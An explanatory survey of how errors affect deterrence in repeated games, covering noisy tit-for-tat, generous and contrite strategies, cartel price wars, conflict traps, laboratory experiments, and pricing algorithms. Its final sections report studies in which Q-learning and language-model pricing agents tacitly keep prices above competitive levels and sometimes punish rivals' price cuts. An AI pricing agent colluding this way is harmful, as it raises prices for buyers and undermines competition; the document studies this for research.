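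In the long run, the pair enters and leaves each state equally often. If P is the share of rounds at peace and F the share in a feud, then 2εP = εF, so F is twice P. By the same reasoning, F is twice the share of mutual striking. The pair therefore spends a quarter of its time at peace, half in feuds and a quarter in mutual striking. Each agent holds half the time, and its average payoff is 2.25 instead of 3.

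The share of rounds spent in conflict doesn't depend on the error rate, because errors both start and end conflicts. At an error rate of 1 percent, about 50 rounds of peace alternate with about 150 rounds of conflict. At 0.1 percent, the figures are about 500 and 1,500. The calculation ignores rounds in which both agents err, but the exact transition matrix in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* (El Seidy, Arafat and Taha, 2013) leads to the same shares. The result for tit-for-tat is also the same whether an agent carries out its own move wrongly or misreads the other's last move.

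### How much to forgive

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat does badly at arbitrarily low noise levels, and that some unconditional generosity can fix this without inviting exploitation. Suppose an agent that has just been struck holds anyway with probability q. An opponent that strikes once and then holds gets 5 in the first round. In the second, it gets 3 if the agent forgives and 0 if it retaliates, for an average of 3q. Holding in both rounds would have given it 6. The opponent therefore gains nothing by striking if 5 + 3q ≤ 6, so q can be at most one third.

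An opponent that strikes in every round would average 1 + 4q, which is no more than 3 as long as q is at most one half. The limit of one third is stricter, so it applies. In general, if the payoffs are T for striking an agent that holds, R for peace, P for mutual striking and S for holding while struck, the limit on q is the smaller of 1 − (T−R)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P).

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested strategies of this kind in noisy simulations, and a generous version of tit-for-tat won. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* describe their set-up, in which a strategy consists of one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates and another after the partner defects.

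| Chance of forgiving a strike | Rounds in which an agent holds, 1% errors | Rounds in which an agent holds, 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 66% | 92% |
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1/3 | 97% | 99.7% |

When the chance of forgiveness is one third, each strike has a two-thirds chance of provoking another, so a mistaken strike leads to two more on average. Forgiveness only has to be much more common than errors, so its rate can be well below the limit. A lower rate leaves a margin of safety if an opponent values a successful strike more than expected.

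An agent can also shorten a feud by accepting punishment. Under contrite tit-for-tat, an agent that strikes by mistake does not hit back when the other agent retaliates, so the feud ends after one reply. Teravainen shows in *Optimal Behavior of Contrite Tit-for-Tat Under Infinitesimal Rate of Error* that this strategy is an efficient equilibrium as the error rate approaches zero. But an agent can be contrite only if it knows that it struck. If B wrongly believes that A struck, A sees B's retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

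Win-stay, lose-shift handles both kinds of error. An agent repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or a 0. If one agent strikes by mistake, both strike in the next round and then return to holding. The strategy is weak against an opponent that always strikes, which gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. That averages 3, the same as peace, so the opponent would gain by attacking if striking an agent that holds paid any more than 5.

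### Punishing bad luck

These strategies assume that an agent usually sees what the other did, but often it sees only a result that could have had another cause. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel whose members agree to limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so a low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that demand has fallen.

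In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose without a cartel, keep it there for a fixed number of periods, and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and every firm knows this, so price wars result only from bad luck. The firms still have to fight them, because if low prices had no consequences, each firm would gain by producing more. No firm gains by sitting out a price war either, because cutting its output while the others expand would only reduce its profit.

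Unlike the defender in the one-encounter deterrence game, both sides in a repeated game can know that an alarm is false and still fight, because each expects the other to fight.

Longer punishments deter more strongly but waste more whenever bad luck triggers them. In Green and Porter's model, the extra profit a firm gains by producing slightly more must equal the expected loss from the added risk of a price war. The most profitable scheme also gives up some profit in normal times. The firms restrict output less than a monopolist would, which lets them have fewer or shorter price wars.

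A similar trade-off arises in the strike game. Suppose two very patient agents see a shared alarm instead of each other's moves. It sounds with probability a when both hold and with probability b when one of them strikes. After an alarm, both strike for n rounds and then go back to holding. Striking during peace gains an agent 2 at once and raises the chance of punishment by b − a. The punishment costs it n rounds at a payoff of 1 instead of its long-run average, which is 1 + 2/(1+an) because false alarms also interrupt the peace. A strike does not pay if

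2 ≤ (b−a) × 2n/(1+an), or n ≥ 1/(b−2a).

With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, this gives:

| Chance that the alarm sounds after a strike | Shortest punishment that deters | Share of rounds in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 rounds | 3.8% |
| 50% | 3 rounds | 5.7% |
| 10% | 17 rounds | 25% |
| 4% | none | – |

Every row has the same rate of false alarms during peace, but the agents spend over six times as much of their time in conflict when the alarm detects 10 percent of strikes as when it detects 90 percent. When it detects 4 percent, no punishment is long enough to deter a strike, because lengthening the punishment also makes peace less valuable.

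Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices in which bad luck triggers a price war in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and each war lasts ten weeks. There is then about one war a year, and 80 percent of weeks are normal. If each war lasted 20 weeks, only 67 percent of weeks would be normal. The figures are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s. Green and Porter regard those estimates as presumptive evidence that such equilibria exist, but acknowledge that the model applies directly to few industries.

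Yared (2010), in *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, applied the same logic to war. An aggressive country demands concessions from another country, which sometimes cannot make them. When concessions don't arrive, the aggressor cannot tell whether the other country was unable or unwilling to make them. It must sometimes go to war anyway, even though the other country may have been unable to comply, because otherwise that country would always claim to be unable. One of Yared's examples is the First Barbary War, which followed missed American tribute payments to the Barbary States of North Africa.

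In Yared's model, the aggressor can forgive early failures, but it demands larger concessions after each one, and a long enough run of failures leads to war. The war can end in another chance at peace. The countries can keep alternating between war and peace indefinitely only if both are patient, war is very destructive and concessions require little sacrifice. Otherwise they eventually reach permanent war. A harsher possible punishment can make actual punishments shorter, because the threat of it lets the aggressor forgive more.

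### When only one side sees the warning

Green and Porter's firms can punish together because they all see the same price. Seeing the same signal also matters a great deal in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of territorial claims. In each period, one side claims as much as it dares, and the other sees an imprecise measure of the claim and decides whether to fight. Patient players can use a tripwire, a level of the measure above which the defender must fight. It works if a modest claim rarely crosses it and a slightly larger one is much more likely to.

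If both sides see the measure, a defender that fails to fight when it should can expect worse treatment later. If only the defender sees it, nobody else can tell when it lets a violation pass. The defender knows that in equilibrium any violation is due to bad luck, so it is tempted to avoid the fight. The attacker expects this, so the tripwire no longer deters it.

### Traps and cycles

So far, each side has known what the other wants. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study repeated conflict in which neither side knows whether the other is peaceful or hostile. A peaceful side prefers mutual peace to a surprise attack, while a hostile side always attacks. The two sides take turns moving first, and the second mover sees the first move imperfectly before responding. A peaceful move sometimes looks hostile, but a hostile one never looks peaceful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky simplify the analysis by assuming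 that both sides care only about the current period.

Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side and mutual conflict 0, while a surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −1 to the victim. Each side initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is hostile, and each peaceful move has a 1 percent chance of looking hostile. A peaceful side that moves first will then refrain from attacking as long as it thinks the other is less than about 50 percent likely to be hostile.

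Suppose both sides are peaceful, and B misreads A's opening move as an attack. B's estimate of the probability that A is hostile jumps from 10 to 92 percent, because a hostile opponent is a far more likely explanation than an accident with a 1 percent chance of happening. B therefore attacks, and attacks again when its turn comes to move first.

If A can see that B misread the move, A knows why B is attacking and does not become more suspicious. The next time A moves first, it holds, and 99 times in 100 B sees this correctly. A hostile side would never have held, so B then knows that A is peaceful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when misperceptions are visible to both sides, two peaceful sides are certain to settle into peace eventually.

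If A cannot see what B saw, A knows only that B seems to have attacked. B may have misread A's first move, or A may have misread B's, but both accidents are rare, so A's suspicion rises to 85 percent and A attacks when it next moves first. B expected this whether A was hostile or peaceful but frightened, so it learns nothing and keeps attacking. The two sides fight in every later period, although both are peaceful and neither has made a reasoning error. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, B's misperception has led to a misunderstanding, because A does not know what B perceived.

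Forgetting can end such a conflict. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models each side as successive generations that see only the other side's most recent move. A generation that sees an attack knows how long ago the last fresh attempt at peace was, but not when or how the fighting began. The more time has passed since that attempt, the more chances there have been for an accident to start the fighting, so the attack is weaker evidence that the opponent is hostile. Eventually a peaceful generation decides that it is worth refraining from attack again, which restores peace between peaceful sides until the next misperception.

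With the payoffs above, the chance of a misperception hardly affects the share of time in conflict:

| Chance that a peaceful move looks hostile | Periods between fresh attempts at peace | Share of periods in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 118 | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | 1,179 | 5.7% |

A peaceful generation tries again once an accidental conflict is about as likely as a hostile opponent. At the start, one opponent in ten is hostile and the rest are peaceful, so the chance that two peaceful sides are in conflict by accident has to reach about one in nine. If accidents are ten times rarer, this takes about ten times as long, so every cycle has about an 11 percent chance of an accident, whatever the error rate. On average, the accident comes about halfway through the cycle, and the fighting lasts until the cycle ends. The sides therefore spend a little under 6 percent of their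 time in conflict.

This is also why mistrust has to fall. If each side initially saw a 1 percent chance that the other was hostile, the chance of an accidental conflict would have to reach only about 1 percent before a generation tried again. As misperceptions became extremely rare, the share of time in conflict would approach 0.5 percent, compared with 23 percent if the initial suspicion were 30 percent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that conflict between peaceful sides disappears if misperceptions and mistrust both approach zero, but not if only misperceptions do. A hotline or mediator that only made misperceptions rarer might therefore do little good, because the conflicts that still occurred would last longer.

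The result holds even if generations do not know how long ago the last attempt at peace was. They then try again at random, and with the same payoffs, conflict takes up about 11 percent of the time. Remembering several past moves instead of one makes the cycles irregular but does not stop peaceful generations from trying again.

The assumption that players care only about the present matters more. A patient side might risk being attacked to find out whether the other is peaceful, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that far-sighted leaders could break a trap this way. They also point to Colombia, where civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives repeatedly stopped and restarted from 1851 until a power-sharing agreement in 1957. The pattern fits their model, but they say it would take serious empirical work to tell whether their mechanism explains it.

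### What might carry over to automated agents

These models describe people, firms and states, so applying them to software is a matter of inference.

Shared logs come closest to meeting the assumption that both sides can see misperceptions, but they would have to record what each agent perceived as well as what it did. From a log of actions alone, A would learn that B had struck, but not that B had just registered an attack that never happened. Two companies whose agents trade with each other might agree to share such records. Hostile states probably would not, and either kind of party could forge them.

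An agent that starts each session with little record of earlier ones resembles a generation with short memory. That could help it escape a trap, but it would also forget any proof that the other side was peaceful, so the next misperception could start another conflict. Short memory alone is also not enough to escape. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's generations try peace again because they work out how likely an accident was. A program that only copies the other side's last move is playing tit-for-tat, and its conflict will end only with another error. An agent that keeps a long private history is closer to the model with permanent traps.

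Faster agents reach their long-run behavior sooner. At ten rounds a second, two tit-for-tat agents with an error rate of 0.1 percent would, on average, stay at peace for 50 seconds and then fight for two and a half minutes. Speed also has the same effect as patience, because the next round matters almost as much as the current one when it is only a tenth of a second away. This makes threats of future punishment more effective, provided the agent's objective covers future rounds. But if a conflict can end only when a person resets the agents, a ten-minute delay means 6,000 rounds of fighting.

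Identical copies might trust each other more, which corresponds to a lower initial suspicion, but only if each knows that the other is a copy with similar instructions, since the same model can serve a peaceful operator or a hostile one. Copies may also make the same errors at the same time. If two tit-for-tat agents always erred together, they would switch between mutual holding and mutual striking. Each would still strike half the time, but the average payoff would fall to 2, from 2.25 with independent errors. Forgiveness would raise the share of rounds in which each agent holds by as much as it does with independent errors, because an agent's chance of holding depends only on the other's last move.

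## Experiments with people

In theory, small errors can end a peace, barely affect it or even help support it, depending on how the players respond to them. Economists have tested several of these responses by having students play for money. None of their experiments reproduces the standoff game exactly.

### Choosing where to attack

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes that players choose better options more often, but not always. Holt and Palfrey (2022), in *Bilateral Conflict*, tested it against Nash equilibrium with 96 students at the University of Virginia, who played in fixed pairs for 40 rounds. In each round, the attacker chose one of two targets to attack and the defender chose one to guard. At first, the attacker earned 2 points for attacking target 1 if it was guarded and 8 if not, and 4 or 7 points for attacking target 2. The defender lost whatever the attacker gained.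 Each point was worth 10 cents.

Some pairs then played a version in which target 1 was worth 4 points more, guarded or not. Nash equilibrium predicts that attackers will choose target 1 as often as before, even though it is worth more, because the defender guards it just enough to cancel the extra value. Other pairs started with 3 and 6 points for target 1, and the experimenters then doubled both. Nash equilibrium predicts that this change will reduce attacks on target 1.

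| Points for target 1 (guarded, unguarded) | Share of attacks on target 1: Nash | QRE | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 33% | 36% | 33% |
| 3, 6 | 50% | 41% | 49% |
| 6, 12 | 33% | 59% | 61% |

Nash equilibrium does slightly better than QRE in the first two rows but fails badly in the third. When the value of target 1, the more valuable target, rose by 4 points, defenders did not shift far enough towards guarding it, which left it well worth attacking. They cut the time they spent guarding target 2 from 41 to 19 percent, whereas Nash equilibrium required a drop from 56 to 11 percent.

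The QRE figures all use one precision, λ = 0.70, fitted to the data. At that precision, a player picks an option about 33 percent of the time if it is 10 cents worse and about 3 percent of the time if it is 50 cents worse. A precision from one experiment can sometimes be useful in another. Holt and Palfrey describe a study of patrols at Los Angeles airport that planned the defence using a λ from earlier work. Against 40 people playing attackers online, this plan usually stopped more attacks than plans based on other models of behaviour.

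Holt and Palfrey also treated the payoffs for target 2 as unknown and estimated them from the players' choices. The true values were 7 and 4. QRE gave 7.1 and 3.7, which was closer than the 7.6 and 3.1 from Nash equilibrium. This is encouraging for political scientists who infer governments' payoffs from their behaviour in crises, but the estimates relied on knowing the payoffs for target 1, and in real crises no comparable payoffs are known.

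The game has no peaceful outcome that could break down, so it cannot test whether mutual fear makes errors multiply. The standoff game could be used to test this. If a λ of 0.70 per 10 cents carried over to it, two players with c at 20 cents and d at 80 cents would have no peaceful equilibrium, but tripling both stakes would restore one.

### Acting on unreliable signals

Bagwell's result implies that even slight noise can remove the benefit of being seen to move first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with 142 subjects in Berlin. A leader chose between two moves, here called attacking and refraining, and a follower replied after seeing a signal that was wrong 0, 1 or 10 percent of the time. The game came from a model of competing firms, but the leader's incentives were those of the attacker in the deterrence game. For any given reply, attacking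 earned the leader 1.60 marks more than refraining. Refraining earned the leader more only if it led the follower to reply mildly. The follower's incentives differed from a defender's in one respect, since the follower earned most when the leader attacked and it replied in kind.

With 1 percent noise, 13 of 20 leaders refrained from attacking in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14 of 20, and from 3 to 9 of 11 in a separate ten-round session. Bagwell's equilibrium without randomising, in which leaders always attack, therefore described beginners fairly well when the noise was high, but not experienced players. The version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* published in 2000 added a fourth level of signal quality and reached the same conclusion.

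Refraining persisted because followers treated the signal as true. More than 90 percent of the time, they replied mildly to a signal that the leader had refrained. In the sessions with 10 percent noise, they retaliated after 74 of 84 signals of an attack (88 percent). The rate would have been only about 63 percent in the peaceful equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens identified. The higher rate was partly justified, because many leaders were still attacking. People who trust signals this much deter attacks well, but they also retaliate after most false alarms.

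False alarms and missed attacks should weaken deterrence equally if a potential attacker cares only about average payoffs, because each reduces the extra punishment that an attack brings. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this with 192 students in Milan. A player with €10 could steal €10 from another player. The fine was also €10, so with perfect enforcement a thief ended up no richer than an honest player.

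In the first study, 48 students faced every condition. With perfect enforcement, 29 percent stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81 percent stole, and when half of the honest players were fined by mistake, 87 percent stole. In the second study, each of 144 students made a single choice, and the gap between the two kinds of error was wider. There, 75 percent stole under missed punishment and 92 percent under wrongful punishment.

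The difference came from what the players stood to lose. With missed punishment, honesty left a player with €10 for certain, while theft left them with €10 or €20. With wrongful punishment, theft left them with €10 for certain, while honesty left them with €10 or nothing. Theft was worth €5 more on average in both cases, but most people mind falling from €10 to nothing more than they mind missing a rise from €10 to €20. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this explanation by changing the starting sums. Theft rates were 94 percent among players who faced missed punishment and started with nothing, and 78 percent among those who faced wrongful punishment and started with €20. When the expected gain in utility was the same, the type of error made no measurable difference.

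False alarms may therefore weaken deterrence more when the potential attacker is poor or vulnerable, while a program that maximises its average payoff would respond equally to both errors. But theft never left a player worse off than honesty, so players had no reason to refrain except conscience or dislike of the act. The experiment did not test how errors weaken the deterrent effect of a punishment large enough to make an attack unprofitable.

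### Waiting for a second strike

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 subjects at a Harvard laboratory play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their moves. Games had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after each round, so they averaged about eight rounds. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3 to 8, depending on the version.

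At the highest benefit, the results in the last four games of each session were:

| Chance that the computer reverses a move | Moves that were holds | Held after the partner's first strike | Returned to holding after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

At an error rate of 1/16, errors reversed about one move in an average game, yet players held as often as they did without errors because they became more patient. Many wrote afterwards that they had excused a first strike because it was probably a mistake. When the error rate doubled to 1/8, players held less often, and the share who seemed to strike in every round rose from 5 to 23 percent.

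Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies best described each group's play. At the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, only about 7 percent of players used tit-for-tat, and there was no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even though two players using it would have been in equilibrium. About 20 percent struck only after two strikes in a row, and another 12 percent also waited for two strikes in a row but then struck twice. Others waited for two or three bad rounds and then never held again.

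Patience was profitable when the benefit of holding was large enough to support a cooperative equilibrium. In those versions, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. At the lowest benefit, where no such equilibrium exists, striking in every round was both the most common strategy and the most profitable, and players held only 32 percent of the time. A player can exploit patience by striking in alternate rounds, because an opponent who waits for two consecutive strikes will never retaliate. The estimates showed no significant share of players doing this.

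Errors can even help sustain a patient threat. Suppose both players hold until two consecutive rounds contain a strike, and then strike forever. A player could safely strike once in the first round if there were no errors, but when errors are possible, an accidental strike in the next round would start permanent conflict. At the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, this risk makes the strategy an equilibrium, which it would not be without errors.

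The players also made their own errors. The fitted model implies that they departed from their strategies in about 5 percent of choices when the computer reversed no moves and about 9 percent when it did. Some of these departures may be deliberate moves that fit none of the 20 strategies, but people still make some errors when an experimenter sets the error rate to zero. FORRT's replication record for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one attempt to repeat the main finding, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

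### Striking out of fear

In other experiments, people have no material reason to attack, and researchers count how often they do so anyway. In Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), two players built up earnings over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim lost all earnings so far and most future income, and could no longer strike back. By comparing four versions of the game, Abbink and de Haan found that subjects did not attack out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that others would. Up to 80 percent of subjects struck, although trust could reduce hostility considerably. In Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game*, people also sometimes paid to attack in what they saw as self-defence when they would have earned more by staying passive.

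In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons. In each of 12 rounds, 228 Australian students earned money from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. They could strike their opponent for AU$1.50 in any of these rounds or in a thirteenth. A strike disabled only the opponent if the attacker had more rockets, both players if they had the same number, and only the attacker if the attacker had fewer. Players who cared only about money, and knew that their opponents did too, would never have bought a rocket or struck.

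| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Both see each other's rockets | 29 | 45% |
| Neither sees the other's rockets | 29 | 10% |
| Visible, and one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| The same head start, plus gains from trade | 26 | 27% |

When rockets were visible, 12 pairs bought one every round and stayed level. The other 17 pairs developed an imbalance, and in 13 of them the stronger player attacked, usually at once. When rockets were hidden, 16 pairs had an imbalance at some point, but nobody exploited it because players could not know whether an attack would backfire. Players spent about the same on rockets in both versions. Visibility can therefore harm deterrence when it reveals that one side is vulnerable, even though openness about mistakes and intentions is helpful in theory.

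Fear was probably not the only motive in this version. A player who was ahead could stay safe by buying a rocket every round, but a single strike cost less than two more rockets. Three players also struck in the final round, when they had nothing left to protect. The 80 percent figure from the original game, which had no arms to pay for, is better evidence of the effect of fear.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment in which the possible victim, a rising player, could not attack. The declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning an early war but only a 30 percent chance of winning a later one. An early war was worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, but the rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and could not bind itself to an offer in the second. Theory therefore predicts that the declining player will always fight early.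 It predicts no war if the initial chance of winning is 70 percent, which lowers the value of fighting to 9 tokens, or if the rising player can make a binding promise about the second stage.

The 230 students in these three versions fought early in 57, 41 and 44 percent of cases. The differences were in the predicted direction but far smaller than theory implied. Even when the rising player offered all 10 tokens, 25 percent of declining players chose a war worth 9. A token was worth about three US cents, so this mistake cost them very little. In a further version where war cost much more, a generous first offer almost eliminated early attacks. Decision noise would produce this pattern, though attitudes to risk and ideas of fairness probably contributed.

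### Applying the results to machines

These experiments are better evidence about which conditions change behaviour than about how often machines will err. The error rates come from students playing for small sums. Taken literally, the precision that Holt and Palfrey estimated implies that a person would make a $5 mistake less than once in a trillion choices, and nobody is that careful. In the arms race with hidden rockets, one student struck in the first round, disabled both players and later called it a mistake. It cost that student at least AU$16 in expected future income. The session had included about 25 minutes of instructions and checks. One case cannot establish a rate, but it shows that people can still make mistakes when those mistakes are expensive.

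Some results also depend more on human motives than others. Waiting for a second strike helps whenever errors are common and enough opponents are willing to cooperate, so a program facing the same opponents would benefit too. But software might lack the fear of a spiteful opponent, or might acquire it from its designers or training data, and the students' strike rates don't show which. The students also knew the rules and the chance of a computer error exactly, whereas the operator of a real system may have only a rough estimate of its rival's error rate.

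Rare errors are hard to study in short sessions. In Huck and Müller's condition with 1 percent noise, only one of 100 signals was wrong, so subjects were responding almost entirely to the announcement that errors could happen. At an error rate of one in a million, even a thousand such sessions would probably contain no errors. Software can play enough rounds to include such errors, but researchers still have to measure each program's response separately.

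## Pricing algorithms: do they deter one another?

Two firms that sell similar goods can both earn more at a high price, but each can earn still more by undercutting the other. The high price may last because each firm expects a price cut to provoke costly retaliation, which is deterrence. It may also last because neither firm has discovered that a cut would be profitable. Market records are often not enough to tell these explanations apart. When software sets the prices, though, an experimenter can stop both programs from learning further, force one to cut its price and see how the other responds.

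Most of the experiments below use the same simulated market, in which two firms sell products that cost 1 per unit to make. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither firm gains by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, their joint profit is highest and each earns 0.34 per period. If one firm cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at the monopoly price, it earns 0.41 and its rival earns 0.20. If both then charge the competitive price for one period, each earns 0.22. The firm gains 0.07 from the cut and loses 0.11 in one period of price war, so even a short war is enough to deter the cut.

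### Price wars that nobody programmed

The claim that pricing software learns to punish goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which paired agents that used Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table that estimates the total future profit from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. After each move, it adjusts the entry for that situation and action towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of the situation it reached.

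Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price of each firm, which gives 225 possible situations. The agents chose prices at random less often as training went on. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet after hundreds of thousands of periods they typically settled on prices that earned them roughly 85 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing.

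Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to undercut for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. After a small forced cut, both agents then charged even less, which looks more like a price war than a drift back to normal. Forced cuts lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. The extra profit also shrank to 16 percent when the agents gave much less weight to the future, as one would expect if the threat of later punishment sustained it.

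None of the agents learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the random moves during training, which would sooner or later have triggered a permanent punishment and left both agents stuck in it. Errors during learning may therefore favour forgiving strategies.

### Hidden cheating

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020; journal version 2021), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues moved the agents to a market adapted from Green and Porter. The agents chose how much to produce and could not tell whether a low price came from cheating or weak demand.

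The agents achieved 84 percent of the possible extra profit when demand was constant and each saw the other's output. They achieved 76 percent when demand had two levels, 290 and 310, and 72 percent when it had five levels between 250 and 350. After adjusting for other differences between the versions, Calvano and colleagues attributed losses of about 9 percentage points with two levels and 17 with five to hiding each agent's output from the other.

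The agents produced more whenever the price fell, so chance drops in demand started price wars too. They remembered only one price, so they could not track how long a war had lasted. Instead, they punished less as the price recovered, and the war gradually ended. But a rival that overproduced while demand was high drew a milder response, because high demand kept the price up. When demand varied more widely, the agents hardly reacted to changes among the higher prices, so small increases in a rival's output could go unpunished.

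### Looking for a punishment rule

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, questioned whether these price wars were punishments at all. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents, 2,048 in all, in the original market and then switched learning off. The familiar pattern appeared, and a one-period cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. They then ran five tests for a punishment rule:

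- **Harmless surprises.** Forcing an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level also made its rival cut, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- **A real punisher.** Each agent met a scripted opponent that kept its price high until undercut and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it, and they never went back to cooperating.
- **Sensible replies.** The agents' responses to different rival prices had only a weak relation to the most profitable responses, with an average correlation of 0.18.
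- **The return to high prices.** In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same long-run pattern, so prices would recover after any disturbance. Pairs of random tables also returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time, though they took about 14 periods instead of five.
- **Capacity.** Hand-written punishment rules worked in a table of the same size, so the agents could have represented such a rule.

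Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired agents from separate training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar collapse in 2020 when they swapped the agents' partners, but they let the agents keep learning, and profits largely recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

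Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best possible strategy against each frozen partner. Switching to it raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 agents already had a best strategy. Calvano and colleagues had estimated the average loss from imperfect play at 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure allows for only one changed move before the agent returns to its old table, while theirs allows for an entirely new plan.

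They conclude that high prices persist because the agents never try the deviations that would be profitable. As random moves die out during training, the agents stop visiting unusual situations, and the table entries for those situations remain largely untrained. In Selten's theory, even vanishingly rare errors force players to plan sensibly for every situation, but a learning agent needs errors common enough for it to experience each situation repeatedly.

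### How much deterrence is left?

Part of this dispute is about how to interpret one finding. Calvano and colleagues also found that in 92 percent of sessions, prices returned to the long-run level from any starting point. They saw this as evidence that the agents could restart cooperation after a deviation, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso see it as evidence that the return is not a response to anything in particular.

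*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) supports the older interpretation. It reports punishment in every simulation that reached equilibrium play, so the pattern did not come from averaging unrelated price movements. In some of the other simulations, the punishment was too weak to make the tested price cut unprofitable, and more learning did not strengthen it.

Two of the five tests weaken the case for deterrence less than they seem to. An agent that cuts its price after any surprise still makes undercutting costly, even if it responds to a price rise in the same way. The agents that undercut the scripted punisher could not learn that it differed from their old partner, because their tables were frozen.

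The 17.5 percent gain is harder to dismiss, because a threat offers little protection against a capable opponent if a well-planned attack can profitably get around it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the gain fell to 10.4 percent. Finding the best attack requires detailed knowledge of the partner's strategy, though a rival might get that by probing the partner's algorithm or stealing a copy. The evidence therefore supports a narrow kind of deterrence, in which a familiar partner loses by making a simple one-period price cut.

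### Do language models enforce high prices?

Language models can set prices without any training in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents kept prices above the competitive level. The agents often wrote about avoiding price wars in their plans, and when the experimenters inserted concerns about price wars into the plans, prices rose. Each agent also tended to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if it were punishing price cuts.

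Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same tendency. But the tendency was stronger under the prompt that produced lower prices, which weakens the case that punishment was keeping prices high.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested retaliation directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compared its rival's behaviour with that in the original. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched a 10 percent cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated. An agent told to care only about current profit also followed its rival's past prices, so following a rival's prices is poor evidence of punishment.

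Tran and Yu also trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, against three kinds of rival and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Prices between copies | Response to a 10% cut | Effect on the agent that cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | near competitive | almost none | – |
| Tit-for-tat | just above monopoly | none | gained in all 3 runs |
| A frequent cheat | high in 7 of 9 runs | matched it when prices were high | lost in 4 of those 7 |

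The agents trained against tit-for-tat had learned to avoid provoking retaliation but not to retaliate. Two of them could stay at a high price indefinitely, each deterred by a threat the other would not carry out. In the first run of each kind, their profits were almost identical to those of two agents that did retaliate, so an observer could not have used prices or profits to tell which pair would retaliate.

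Even the agents that matched price cuts deterred only large ones. On average, cutting prices by up to 5 percent was profitable, while cutting them by 20 percent lost money. A costly price war would have stopped the cheat they met in training, but no language model discovered this unaided. In the nine main runs, each model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to wage one in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about 30 times as much experience.

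Tran and Yu then forced a price war into one reply in ten during training. All four runs learned to wage price wars, but in three of them the copies did so mostly in situations like those where it had been forced. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might generalise better. Still, an agent is unlikely to learn costly, rarely tried retaliation by trial and error.

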